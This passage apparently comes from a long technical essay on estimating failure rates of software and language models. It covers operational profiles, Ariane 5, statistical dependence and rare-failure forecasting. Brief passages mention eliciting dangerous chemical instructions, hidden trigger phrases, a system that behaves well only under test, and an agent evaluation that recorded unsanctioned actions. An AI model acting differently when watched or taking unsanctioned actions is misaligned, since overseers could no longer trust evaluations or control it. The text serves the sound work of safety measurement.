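The zero-failure bound uses only whether each trial failed. But a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and testers with access to those probabilities can calculate how likely a particular harmful answer was even if the model never gave it. They can then tell a near miss from a query that carried almost no risk.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a forecasting method on this idea. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The more queries a service receives, the more likely it is to receive one with an unusually high elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues estimate how quickly the highest elicitation probability rises with the number of queries, and extrapolate to query counts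 they have not tested.

They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set, relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score higher. They extend this line to predict the score of the worst query in a much larger set.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the scores follow a straight line, each further tenfold increase shrinks the exponent by a third of its remaining size. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have a probability of about 0.002, and the worst of 100,000 about 0.017. A behaviour that looked almost impossible in testing would be quite likely to appear if someone sent the worst of those 100,000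 queries a few dozen times.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. For specific harmful answers, 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the elicitation probabilities, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the method based on the highest scores.

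Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence, although a model could word the same dangerous instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

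The straight line depends on an assumption about the tail, the small fraction of queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of a large sample approach one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the Gumbel distribution is the right one here, and that the ten highest scores are far enough into the tail to follow it. They also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution.

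The largest forecasts Jones and colleagues checked covered about three orders of magnitude. They think reaching billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation, but nobody has checked a forecast at that scale. The test set could also miss a separate, very rare group of dangerous queries, such as those containing a hidden trigger phrase. The ten highest scores would then not reflect that group, however well the line fitted.

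Angell and colleagues study a different source of rare failures, the randomness in a model's answers to a single query. They sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five fairly small open models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always output its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1 per cent to 27 per cent. Testing each request only once would have missed most of these failures.

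Sampling so many answers takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They alter the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to make it give harmful answers more often. They then sample answers from the altered model and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If a harmful answer is 100 times as likely under the altered model, it counts as one hundredth of a failure.

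With 500 samples, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Their estimates agreed with those from direct sampling, which needed ten to twenty times as many samples. Testers need access to the model's internals, but they do not need to explain how the model produces the behaviour. They must also check that the altered model produces the same kinds of harm as the original, because the estimate will usually be too low if it almost never produces one of them. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording could change a query's risk by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one query is a poor guide to the risk across a service.

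Testers without access to a model's internals can estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme responses, and generates variations whose responses are at least as extreme, repeating this until it reaches the behaviour of interest. If one prompt in ten passes each of four stages, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. The paper estimates how often 12 models would produce excessively long responses, using as few as 200 evaluations.

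Their prompts are strings of word fragments chosen by a mathematical procedure and have no particular connection to what users type. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. They also describe an OpenAI simulation that uses realistic conversations but loses precision when failures are rare enough. It is still hard to measure very low failure rates under a realistic profile of use.

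When an event's probability is below about one in 100,000, direct sampling takes too much computation even to check estimates of it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation (2026)* deals with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It identifies a weakness in calculations that transform a model's activations to remove the correlations between them and then treat them as independent. Extreme values can still occur together, and ignoring this mainly makes rare events look more likely than they are. Overestimating the probability is safer than underestimating it, but it can still mislead a developer who is choosing between two models.

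### The premises

Forecasts of unseen failures need an assumption about the tail or a way of reaching it. The basic bound does not, but it still depends on four premises that the length of the record cannot establish:

- Future demands come from the same operational profile as the recorded ones. Ladkin requires the two profiles to be identical, and gives the example of software with a maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on. In that mode the software stops doing its normal job. The supplier's operating history would usually contain no such input, so a new use that occasionally produced it would cause failures that the record gave no reason to expect.
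- The trials are repeatable and independent. The system has the same probability of failure throughout, and the result of one demand does not depend on earlier ones. Without this, the assessor cannot multiply 1 − p by itself n times.
- The oracle detects every failure. If reviewers notice only half of them, a record with no observed failures supports a bound of 6/n at 95 per cent confidence instead of 3/n.
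- The system has no way of failing that testing cannot reach. Every kind of failure that could occur in use must have had its proper chance of occurring in the test. A system that behaved well only when it was under test could pass any number of demands and still fail in service.

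## The assumption that future inputs resemble tested inputs

The zero-failure bound works for any mixture of demands. Ladkin used his urn model to refute one reliability expert's claim that the figures in Annex D hold only when every input is equally likely. But a bound obtained by testing one mixture does not apply to a new use with a different mixture.

### A hidden maintenance mode

Ladkin and Littlewood do not accept a distribution that is merely "similar", and their example of a maintenance mode shows why. In that mode the program displays its internal data instead of doing its normal job. The developer knows which combination of inputs switches it on, but an engineer who wants to reuse the program may not. The operating history usually leaves out maintenance sessions because they seem irrelevant to normal use.

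Suppose the engineer's plant matches the recorded distribution except that it produces that combination once in 500 demands. The program will then fail about once in 500 demands, even if its record supports a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000. The two distributions differ only in that combination, and more tests on the recorded inputs would not have revealed the problem.

Ladkin and Littlewood also count bad data from faults elsewhere in the system as inputs to the program. A long record from plants with working sensors is therefore weak evidence of how the program will behave in a plant where one sensor has started sending bad data.

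### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. An inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which works out the rocket's position and movement. The system's software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked.

One step in that software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in flight, so the number grew too large, the conversion failed and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The calculation was not useful after lift-off on Ariane 5, but the developers had kept it because Ariane 4 had needed it.

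Engineers had checked which conversions might overflow and left some unprotected because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. For horizontal velocity, that was true on Ariane 4's trajectory. Nobody had tested the unit on Ariane 5's trajectory, and the board concluded that such a test would have exposed the failure. A test under the right operational profile would therefore have found the problem even if the testers had not suspected the conversion, while a longer record from Ariane 4 would not have helped.

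### How much difference an assessor can tolerate

The assessor can keep the original figure only if future inputs have the same distribution as the tested inputs. An assessor who accepts a weaker bound can tolerate some difference between the distributions, and can calculate how much that difference weakens the bound.

Let P(x) be the probability of demand x in testing and P′(x) its probability in use. Suppose that no demand is more than c times as frequent in use as it was in testing, so that P′(x) ≤ c·P(x) for every x. With O(x) again standing for failure on demand x,

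pfd in use = Σ P′(x)·O(x) ≤ c · Σ P(x)·O(x) = c × pfd in testing

The probability of failure on demand (pfd) therefore grows at most c-fold. It grows by the full factor only if every failing demand becomes c times as common. A change in use could also make failures rarer, but an assessor who does not know which demands fail has to allow for the full increase. The confidence level stays the same, so if c is 3, a bound of 1 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence becomes 3 in 10,000.

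No value of c works for a demand that testing excluded, because any multiple of zero is zero. The assessor then has to fall back on the fact that a system cannot fail on a demand more often than the demand occurs. If b is the bound from testing, u is the total probability of the excluded kinds, and the other demands keep their proportions, then

pfd in use ≤ (1 − u)·b + u

If the tested bound is 1 in 10,000 and one demand in 1,000 is of an untested kind, the new bound is about 1.1 in 1,000, eleven times the old one. Nearly all of it comes from the untested demands, so ten times as many tests of the familiar kinds would lower it only to about 1.01 in 1,000. In the maintenance-mode example, u was 1 in 500. For Ariane 5 it was 1, because every flight would reach speeds that Ariane 4 had not reached at that stage.

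Here, a kind of demand is "untested" if it had no chance of being included in the test. A random sample of real use will miss many rare kinds, but the 3/n rule already allows for failures on those, because each had a chance of being sampled in proportion to how often it occurs.

### Testing before the profile is certain

An assessor who can sort demands into a few kinds can adjust the bound on failure probability for differences between testing and use. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, do this for a protection system that responds to several kinds of plant emergency. They work out how often the system could fail on each kind without making its failure-free test record too unlikely to believe. In the worst case, all the failures belong to the kind with the fewest tests relative to its frequency in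 use. The bound is then multiplied by that kind's share of use divided by its share of the tests.

In their example, a system faces five kinds of demand and completes 3,000 tests without a failure, which supports an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on its probability of failure per demand, at 95 per cent confidence. In the new use, the third kind's share of demands rises by ten percentage points and the fifth kind's falls by the same amount.

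| Kind of demand | Tests | Share of tests | Share in new use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 1 |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 51 |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% | 1 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% | 0.8 |

The bound rises 51-fold under the simple rule, as if only 59 of the 3,000 tests were relevant. An exact calculation gives a rise of about 40-fold, to 4 per cent. Six successes on demands of the third kind cannot rule out a 39 per cent failure rate on such demands. Because these make up 10.2 per cent of future demands, failures on them alone could bring the overall failure rate to about 4 per cent.

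Testers can remedy this with relatively few extra tests if they think of it in time. With 300 more tests of the third kind, a ten-point shift toward any one kind could raise the bound by a factor of only 2.3. Adding 300 tests of every kind would lengthen the original series by half, and the bound would then not rise as long as no kind's share grew by more than ten points. Bishop and Povyakalo estimate that for 50 very infrequent kinds, a minimum of five tests each would add no more than 250 to a series of 4,600.

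Testers need more tests when they do not know the profile. Suppose they know only that there are 20 kinds of demand and that none will make up more than a fifth of the total. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 99 per cent confidence under every profile that fits, they need about 920 tests of each kind, or 18,400 altogether. That is four times the usual number, but it should be manageable for a team with an automated simulator.

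These figures are reliable only if the tests of each kind are a fair sample of how that kind occurs in use. If pump failures in the new plant develop more slowly than the simulated ones, the bound may be wrong even if the share of pump failures is exactly right.

One can also describe the use of a conventional program by counting how often each part of its code runs. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, applies this method to a small program with an opening section and two branches of equal length. If 99 per cent of the tests take one branch and real use is evenly split, the bound on the failure rate rises 17-fold, almost entirely because of the rarely tested branch. If the tests are evenly split, the bound stays the same however real use is divided, because more use of one branch is offset by less use of the other.

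Bishop calls this fair testing and admits that loops, shared subroutines and linked decisions make it hard to achieve in a complete program. He also assumes that each fault lies in one section of code and causes failures in proportion to how often that section runs. His field data from a commercial switching device show a sudden drop in reliability after about a tenth of a year of use, which he thinks may mark the change from field trials to full operation.

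Fair testing has no obvious equivalent for a neural network. A standard language model performs much the same sequence of arithmetic operations on every word it reads, whether the request is simple or dangerous, so a record of which code ran would look the same after a narrow test as after a broad one.

### Open-ended prompts

Reactor engineers can list the kinds of emergency from what they know about the plant, but people can type anything into a language model, and long prompts seldom repeat exactly. If an assessor treats each distinct prompt as its own demand, nearly all future prompts are untested, and the formula allows a probability of failure on demand of almost 1, which gives no useful assurance.

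To check whether future prompts resemble the tested ones, the assessor has to group them. A broad group such as "billing disputes" may keep the same share of prompts for years while the disputes in it change from simple overcharges to arguments about bundled contracts. Narrow groups would reveal this change, but many would contain few or no tests. Even careful grouping by topic can mislead the assessor if the model's success depends on something else, such as the wording of a request or the length of the conversation.

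Good groups contain demands on which the system is about equally likely to fail. Forming such groups requires a causal account of the conditions, and the c-fold rule gives a useful answer only if the groups are good.

### Different users, different reliability

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) reported the GPT-4o scores that showed how much a model's reliability can depend on its user, in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. Their method, HIP-LLM, sorts tasks into domains and subdomains, estimates a success rate for each, and weights the rates by how often users bring each type of task. They tried it on two sets of coding problems and two of reading comprehension, starting a new session for each task.

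GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on yes/no questions about short passages and 55.2 per cent on multiple-choice questions at high-school level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90 and 84 per cent on the same sets. If the mix changes from 90 per cent yes/no questions to 90 per cent multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o's overall score falls from 87.3 to 58.8 per cent, while Sonnet's falls only from 89.4 to 84.6. A buyer who did not know the future mix would therefore have good reason to prefer Sonnet, even though GPT-4o did slightly better on the easier yes/no questions.

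The mix of questions can also change which model is more reliable. GPT-4o-mini, the smaller and cheaper version, scored 89 and 82 per cent. On these figures, GPT-4o is more reliable only if at least 93 per cent of a user's questions are yes/no questions.

The score of 55.2 per cent is suspicious, however, because the smaller model did surprisingly better. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also contradict their own table when they describe their plots for the harder questions, placing GPT-4o above GPT-4o-mini. A problem in the test set-up could have produced the low score. The arithmetic of mixing is sound either way, but these numbers are a poor basis for choosing between the models. The weights do not measure real use either, since the researchers derived their standard weights from the sizes of the benchmarks and then varied them to see the effect.

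They also ran a simulation with a known reliability of 58.6 per cent and known weights for four types of task. A simple Bayesian estimate missed the true reliability by 1.2 percentage points when they added 20 per cent noise to the weights, and by 0.8 points with the correct weights. With ten times as much data, the noisy weights happened to give the smaller error, so chance in the sample mattered more than the weights. This agrees with the c-fold rule, under which small errors in the shares of well-tested task types do little harm.

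Zhao concludes that a reliability claim should name the users it covers. An average over all users can hide a group that gets much worse service. Suppose that 90 per cent of the billing assistant's customers write in English and have a serious failure in 1 per cent of their disputes, while the rest write in another language and have a serious failure in 10 per cent of theirs. The overall rate is 1.9 per cent, below Zhao's hypothetical limit of 2.5 per cent, but the rate for the second group is four times that limit.

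Users also differ in what they need. A customer who can easily telephone the company may accept a model's refusal to answer, while a customer who cannot may consider it a failure. Zhao adds that the people who judge a model's answers may come from a different population than its users, and asks assessors to describe both. He presents these ideas as a research programme and says that nobody has yet validated the whole method on a real service.

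Even a claim about named users goes out of date. Wohlin's *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing* describes this problem for conventional software, where developers add services and customers change their habits. Language models are probably more exposed to it, because users can bring new kinds of tasks without waiting for a new feature. A good record on simple questions may lead customers to trust the assistant with harder ones, to which that record doesn't apply.

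### Users who look for failures

Everything so far rests on the assumption that the mix of demands does not depend on where the system fails. That assumption is false when someone wants the system to fail. Ladkin and Littlewood mention this danger when discussing the maintenance mode, since an insider who knew the secret combination could keep the program out of action almost continually.

Suppose a model gives a seriously harmful answer in one ordinary conversation in 10,000. Someone who tries 10,000 varied prompts, each as likely to produce such an answer, has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one, and can then reuse the prompt that produced it. If one conversation in 1,000 comes from someone who already has a prompt that works, the overall failure rate is about 1.1 in 1,000, just as if those conversations were of a kind that had never been tested. If the prompt spreads online and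 the share rises to one in 100, the failure rate rises to about one in 100, even though the model has not changed.

Developers can hire people to attack a model and record how often they succeed. That success rate applies to attackers with the same skill, time and knowledge of the defences. It is hard to extend to later attackers, who can study the defences and choose inputs to get past them. Zhao therefore leaves security claims to adversarial testing and worst-case reasoning, in which the assessor asks what a capable opponent could achieve rather than what a typical user will meet.

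### Agents that shape what they meet next

An agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running programs or sending messages. Each action affects what the agent sees next, so the agent's own behaviour helps determine its operational profile. Two agents with the same instructions may soon face quite different situations if one deletes a file that the other keeps.

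Small differences can accumulate over a long task. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a kind of situation the tests never included, an agent that takes 50 steps will meet at least one in about 39 per cent of its tasks. A tester who examined single steps would find 99 per cent of them familiar.

Zhao suggests treating the whole task as one demand, from the first instruction to a defined end. The agent's actions then become part of the outcome, and the profile describes only what the agent does not control, such as the starting task, the available tools, the permissions and the ways people may intervene. This makes the statistics manageable again, but each demand is longer and takes more work to test. Tools and outside services may also change while the model stays the same. Testers must also check what the agent did along the way, because it can reach a correct final answer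 and still cause an unacceptable side effect. HIP-LLM excludes agents for a related reason, as it assumes that each task starts afresh and does not affect the next.

A July 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, shows how closely a measured rate depends on the test conditions. With safeguards switched off, the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2 per cent of runs. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound would be between 13 and 14 per cent.

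These figures are a reasonable starting point for predicting another set of runs on similar tasks with the safeguards still off. They are not an estimate for a service in ordinary use, where customers would bring other tasks, the agent would have different permissions, and the company would normally leave the safeguards on. The c-fold rule could help with the change in tasks if someone knew which kinds of task led to the unsanctioned actions and how common those tasks were in use. It can't help with the safeguards, because switching them on changes the system and not just its inputs. The rate in use might be far lower because of the safeguards, or higher if real tasks offered more opportunities for unsanctioned actions than the test did.

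### Sampling and replaying real traffic

The most direct way to get the right test inputs is to take them from actual use. But according to *Estimating the failure rate of evolving software systems* (2000), building a customer's operational profile can be so expensive that many projects instead run the software under a simulated load based on informed guesses, which makes the failure data a doubtful guide to what the customer will experience. A company that runs a language model as an online service can collect real inputs more easily, since the requests pass through its own computers.

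Zhao lists several gaps that remain even with a random sample of those requests. Privacy rules may prevent the company from keeping or reading some conversations, small groups of users contribute few examples, and customers who leave feedback are not typical. Testers can collect more examples from a small group and give each one less weight in the final estimate. The sample also describes only past use, so it cannot show how the system would handle a new kind of demand.

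Replaying old requests to a new version works well when no request depends on an earlier answer. Conversations are harder, because the customer's second message was a reply to the old version's first answer. If the new version asks for an invoice number and the recorded customer replies "yes, that's right", the rest of the replay is no longer a realistic conversation. Testers can avoid this by giving the new version the recorded conversation up to some point and judging only its next answer, but then they learn nothing about where its own answers would have led. The problem is worse for agents, because a recording of a website or database contains no response to an action that the old agent never took. Zhao accepts simulation, replay and deployment records as possible evidence about agents, provided someone justifies the relevance of each to the intended use.

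### A range of plausible profiles

When an assessor cannot defend a single profile with exact frequencies, Zhao proposes using sets or intervals of frequencies, which may be easier to defend. If the kinds of demand are known, the worst-case pfd is easy to calculate, because the pfd is a weighted average and its worst value lies at an extreme of the permitted range. For example, if we know only that each type of reading question makes up between 10 and 90 per cent of the mix, the reported scores imply a reliability between 58.8 and 87.3 per cent for GPT-4o and between 84.6 and 89.4 per cent for Sonnet. Before any allowance for sampling error, Sonnet would meet a requirement of 80 per cent for every permitted mix, but GPT-4o would not.

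A range that reflects the assessor's uncertainty may be too wide to support any useful claim, but it helps to learn this before the system goes into service. The range also covers only the kinds of demand that the assessor thought to include. The assessor can add a category for everything else, but must then justify an upper limit on its share of future demands and assume that the system fails on every demand in it.

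### Restricting use

A company can restrict a system to the uses it has tested rather than extend its claims to untested ones. Zhao's hypothetical billing assistant can read approved information and recommend that a person take over, but it cannot change an account, so whole classes of harmful action are impossible whatever customers type. Makers of automated vehicles similarly limit where and in what weather a vehicle may drive itself.

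It is harder to restrict free text to tested kinds of input than to restrict a vehicle to tested roads. Suppose that a filter catches nine out of ten requests of untested kinds and sends them to staff. In the earlier example, the untested share falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and the bound improves from 1.1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 10,000. But the company needs evidence that the filter catches nine out of ten, and it has no representative sample of requests that it has never seen. It can withhold some known topics while building the filter and then check whether the filter flags them as unfamiliar. This test provides useful evidence, although unforeseen requests may be harder to recognise than the withheld ones.

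### Watching for drift

Monitoring can show when use has moved away from the tests. Zhao recommends light monitoring between full rounds of testing, and stating in advance which changes would mean a claim no longer applies, such as a new group of users or a new source of documents. The record of use should be dated and list the kinds of demand for which there is little evidence. It should be judged by whether it helps predict later failures.

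Monitoring takes time to detect a new kind of request, and users bear the risk meanwhile. Suppose the company with a million conversations a year has staff read 100 of them a day, and a new kind of request starts to make up one conversation in 1,000. The staff would need about 30 days to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. By then customers will have made roughly 80 such requests, and the assistant may have failed on all of them. That may be tolerable for billing errors, which the company can correct later, but not if a single failure could kill someone.

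Frequent checking also raises false alarms. A weekly test for changes in use that has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate will raise about two or three alarms a year even if nothing has changed, and staff may learn to ignore it. Zhao notes that continuous monitoring needs rules that account for these repeated decisions.

The company must also decide which features of the inputs to monitor. An automatic monitor that compares this month's requests with last month's by topic, language and length can miss a change in a more important feature. A monitor that tracked the average of each sensor reading would probably not have detected the combination that switched on the maintenance mode. On Ariane 5, comparing horizontal velocities would have given the warning before launch, but only if someone had known to compare them.

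## The assumptions that trials repeat and failures are noticed

A record can mislead an assessor even when it comes from the right mix of demands. The zero-failure bound also assumes that every trial has the same chance of failing, whatever happened in earlier trials, and that someone notices each failure. A reactor shutdown device meets both assumptions fairly well, but a language model that remembers its users, changes every few months and answers in free text may meet neither.

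### What makes a trial repeatable

In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) breaks a trial into a starting state, an input that triggers the system, and an outcome of success or failure. He describes a simplified shutdown device whose only input is a signal on a line. If the signal stays high for a set time, the device must issue a shutdown command. It then resets all its memory to zero, so every trial starts from the same state regardless of earlier trials.

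Without the reset, the device might carry over a one-byte counter that goes up by three or four in each computation. One byte can hold numbers only up to 255, so a trial that starts with the counter at 255 is certain to fail, while one that starts at zero runs normally. The probability of failure then has no single value, because it depends on how many trials came before.

A trial also needs a definite end, since a program that runs forever never produces an outcome. In Zhao's billing example, a conversation can end with an answer, a referral to staff, the customer's departure or a limit on the number of turns. The assessor must decide beforehand how to score each ending. If customers give up after five useless replies and the company leaves unfinished conversations out of its count, the record will overstate how well the service performs.

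Finally, the version must stay the same. Daniels and Tudor add that it must run on the hardware that the testers used.

Even coin tossing needs conditions like these. Ladkin imagines a company that shows its coins are fair by tossing them indoors, in summer, during office hours. A customer wants to toss them in a beer garden on winter evenings. The hour can't plausibly matter, but temperature changes the size of the coin and the density of the air, and wind may well affect the toss. The company can promise the same results only if the circumstances it believes make a difference stay the same. So the calculation depends on a causal account of the conditions, although nobody has to work out how the coin turns in the air.

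### The dispute of 2022

Daniels and Tudor argued in 2022 that modeling software failures as a Bernoulli process is "fundamentally flawed". One of their examples is a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs and gives a wrong result when the counter passes 65,535 and wraps around to zero. The program succeeds 65,535 times and fails on the next run, when an observer would be most confident in it.

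Another of their programs mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and would have failed the next day.

Ladkin replies that neither example defines a proper trial. The counter keeps a trace of every earlier run, so the runs are not independent, and programmers routinely reset memory for this reason. In the other example, the date is an input and the record contains only past dates, so the record alone gives no grounds for confidence about how the program will behave on later ones. He adds that counting hours calls for a Poisson model or something similar, because a Bernoulli process counts trials without regard to time.

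Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, ask separately whether a method was misused, whether the model is valid and whether the evidence is adequate. They call the leap-year example a textbook mistake, since the testers should have sampled all the dates on which the program would run. The example of the counter concerns whether the model is valid. A Bernoulli model suits reactor protection, where demands may come a year apart and one response is unlikely to affect the next. Other systems need more general models, and their 1997 guidelines had already explained how to deal with programs that have memory. They partly agree with Daniels and Tudor about the adequacy of the evidence, because no practical test can support a target of one failure in a billion hours.

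Daniels and Tudor defended the aircraft standard DO-178C by citing its service record. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is also a statistical argument, only a vaguer one. To apply it to the next aircraft, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that earlier systems had consistently met the target and that following the standard was the reason.

### Which objections survive

In both examples, the program's average failure rate is within the bound that its record supports. At 95 per cent confidence, 65,535 runs without failure support a bound of about 1 failure in 22,000 runs, and the program's long-run failure rate is 1 in 65,536. The leap-year program's record supports a bound of one failure in about 16 months, and that program fails once in four years. The bounds hold partly by luck, because the model's assumptions are false in both cases. It is a mistake to treat a bound on the average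 rate as a forecast for the next run, or as proof that the program is correct.

The general claim that the model is flawed fails, because Daniels and Tudor themselves allow that its assumptions might hold for a safety interlock built from pure logic with no memory. Their example of the counter is still a good objection wherever testers can neither reset the system's state nor sample it. Testers who cannot reset the counter could instead start each trial from a value taken at random from systems in use, so that every trial had the same 1 in 65,536 chance of failing. But they would have to know that the counter existed or copy the entire state of working systems.

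Ladkin's reply answers the leap-year objection only if someone has recognised the date as an input. He accepts that testers will probably leave unrecognised inputs out of the operational profile, and that this makes the resulting claim misleading. The program that stopped working when assessors switched on a GPS jammer had such an input.

The two sides also disagree about what testing many copies shows. Daniels and Tudor say that running a million copies for an hour each gives no confidence that the software will run for two hours. Ladkin considers a million trials of one copy and one trial of each of a million copies to be much the same experiment. He is right about systems that return to their starting state after each trial. But if a program slowly fills its memory, a million one-hour runs may all end before the memory is full.

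Copies can also share circumstances, such as the date. By 28 February 2020, a thousand copies of the leap-year program would have logged 35 million hours without failure. The formula would bound the failure rate at one in nearly 12 million hours, but all thousand copies would fail the next day, 29 February.

### Chats, memories and agents

Starting each chatbot session with an empty context comes close to the shutdown device's reset. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, consider it reasonable to treat results from fresh sessions as independent. Results within a single session can't reasonably be treated as independent, because the model's earlier answers, including any mistakes, become part of its later input.

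A hidden Markov model represents the session. The conversation is always in one of several conditions that nobody can observe directly, and each condition has its own chance of failure for each kind of task. After every task, the conversation has a fixed chance of moving to another condition. The assessor infers the conditions and these chances from the pattern of successes and failures.

Suppose that a conversation is either clear, with a 1 per cent chance of failure per turn, or muddled, with a 30 per cent chance. A clear conversation has a 2 per cent chance of becoming muddled after each turn, and a muddled one has a 10 per cent chance of recovering. In the long run, the model fails on about 6 per cent of turns, but it fails on 23 per cent of turns immediately after a failure and on fewer than 5 per cent of turns immediately after a success. An assessor who treated the turns as independent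 would overestimate how much information the record contains.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues conclude from experiments with Anthropic and OpenAI models that ignoring this kind of dependence may make reliability estimates overconfident. They built their sessions from benchmark questions, so the effect could be stronger or weaker in real conversations. An assessor could avoid the problem by scoring each session as a single trial, but would then learn nothing about how reliability changes during a conversation.

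An assistant with memory doesn't start fresh even in a new session. If it wrongly notes that a customer has cancelled a subscription, it may give bad advice every time the customer returns. Tests on new accounts would never include such a note. Testers could start from copies of the assistant's notes on real customers if privacy rules allow it. Otherwise they could treat each customer's whole history with the assistant as one trial, which leaves far fewer trials.

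The objection about duration applies in full to long-running agents. An agent that works for a week builds up files, notes and unfinished jobs, so thousands of one-hour tests are weak evidence about its sixth day. Testers can restore a clear start and end by counting the whole week as one trial. They would then need about 300 weeks without failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the agent fails in fewer than 1 per cent of weeks. They could run many of those weeks at once, each in its own copy of the working environment.

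Agents that exchange messages or share files cannot count as separate trials, because one agent's mistake can spread to the others. If 20 projects each use 50 cooperating agents, they provide only 20 trials, even though 1,000 agents took part. If all 20 projects succeed, they support an upper bound of about 14 per cent on the chance that a project fails. Copies that never communicate can still fail together if they rely on the same outdated document. Zhao's list of things that separate users may share includes search results, stored data and the routes their requests take to the servers.

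### A service that changes without notice

A language model is only one part of the service that a record describes. Zhao also includes the operator's instructions, the settings for choosing words, the document search and the filters. A company that buys access to a model may control only some of these parts. Zhao cites 2023 work by Chen and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT's behaviour differed substantially between versions only months apart.

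If a provider had replaced the model behind the billing assistant every month, the current version would have handled only about 83,000 of the year's million conversations. With no failures, the 95 per cent bound would be 36 in a million instead of 3 in a million. One day after an update, the new version would have handled about 2,700 conversations, enough for a bound of only about 1 in 900. A company that did not know about the updates would keep using the bound based on the full million.

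Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe work by Littlewood and others on systems that replace an older one. If an assessor has evidence that the new system is no worse than the old one, the old system's record can still support a claim about the new one.

In a simple version of the argument, the assessor adds up doubts. Suppose the assessor is 95 per cent sure that the old version met its limit and 90 per cent sure that the new version is no worse. The chance that either belief is wrong is at most 15 per cent, so the assessor can be at least 85 per cent sure that the new version meets the limit. After five updates, each with a 2 per cent chance of making the system worse, the assessor's minimum confidence would also fall from 95 to 85 per cent, unless new evidence raised it.

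The hard part is showing that the new version is no worse. Retraining may alter every parameter, so assessors usually have to compare the two versions on a set of test questions. A better average score does not rule out a new kind of rare failure.

### Twenty answers from each user

Dependence matters even when the system keeps no memory, because some users' requests are harder than others'. Suppose that a company collects 2,000 responses, 20 from each of 100 users, and that the correlation between two results from the same user is 0.2. On this scale, 0 means that one result tells us nothing about another, and 1 means that all of a user's results are the same. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent responses as

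n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of responses, m is the number per user and ρ is the correlation. Here this is 2,000 divided by 4.8, or about 417.

The figure 4.8 can be interpreted as failures coming in clumps of about five, each affecting a single user. If the true failure rate were 0.15 per cent, the company should expect three failures in 2,000 responses. It would have a 5 per cent chance of seeing none if responses were independent, but a 53 per cent chance if failures came in these clumps, because most samples of 100 users would not include anyone affected. To be cautious, the company should therefore raise its bound from 0.15 per cent to about 0.7 per cent.

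Collecting more responses from the same people hardly helps:

| Users | Responses from each | Total | Equivalent independent responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 417 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 490 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 4,167 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The 100 users' responses can never be worth more than 500 independent ones at this correlation, however many they supply. The company also can't estimate the correlation from a record with no failures. It would have to estimate it from an earlier version, a similar service or the pattern of less serious errors.

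### When more successes lower confidence

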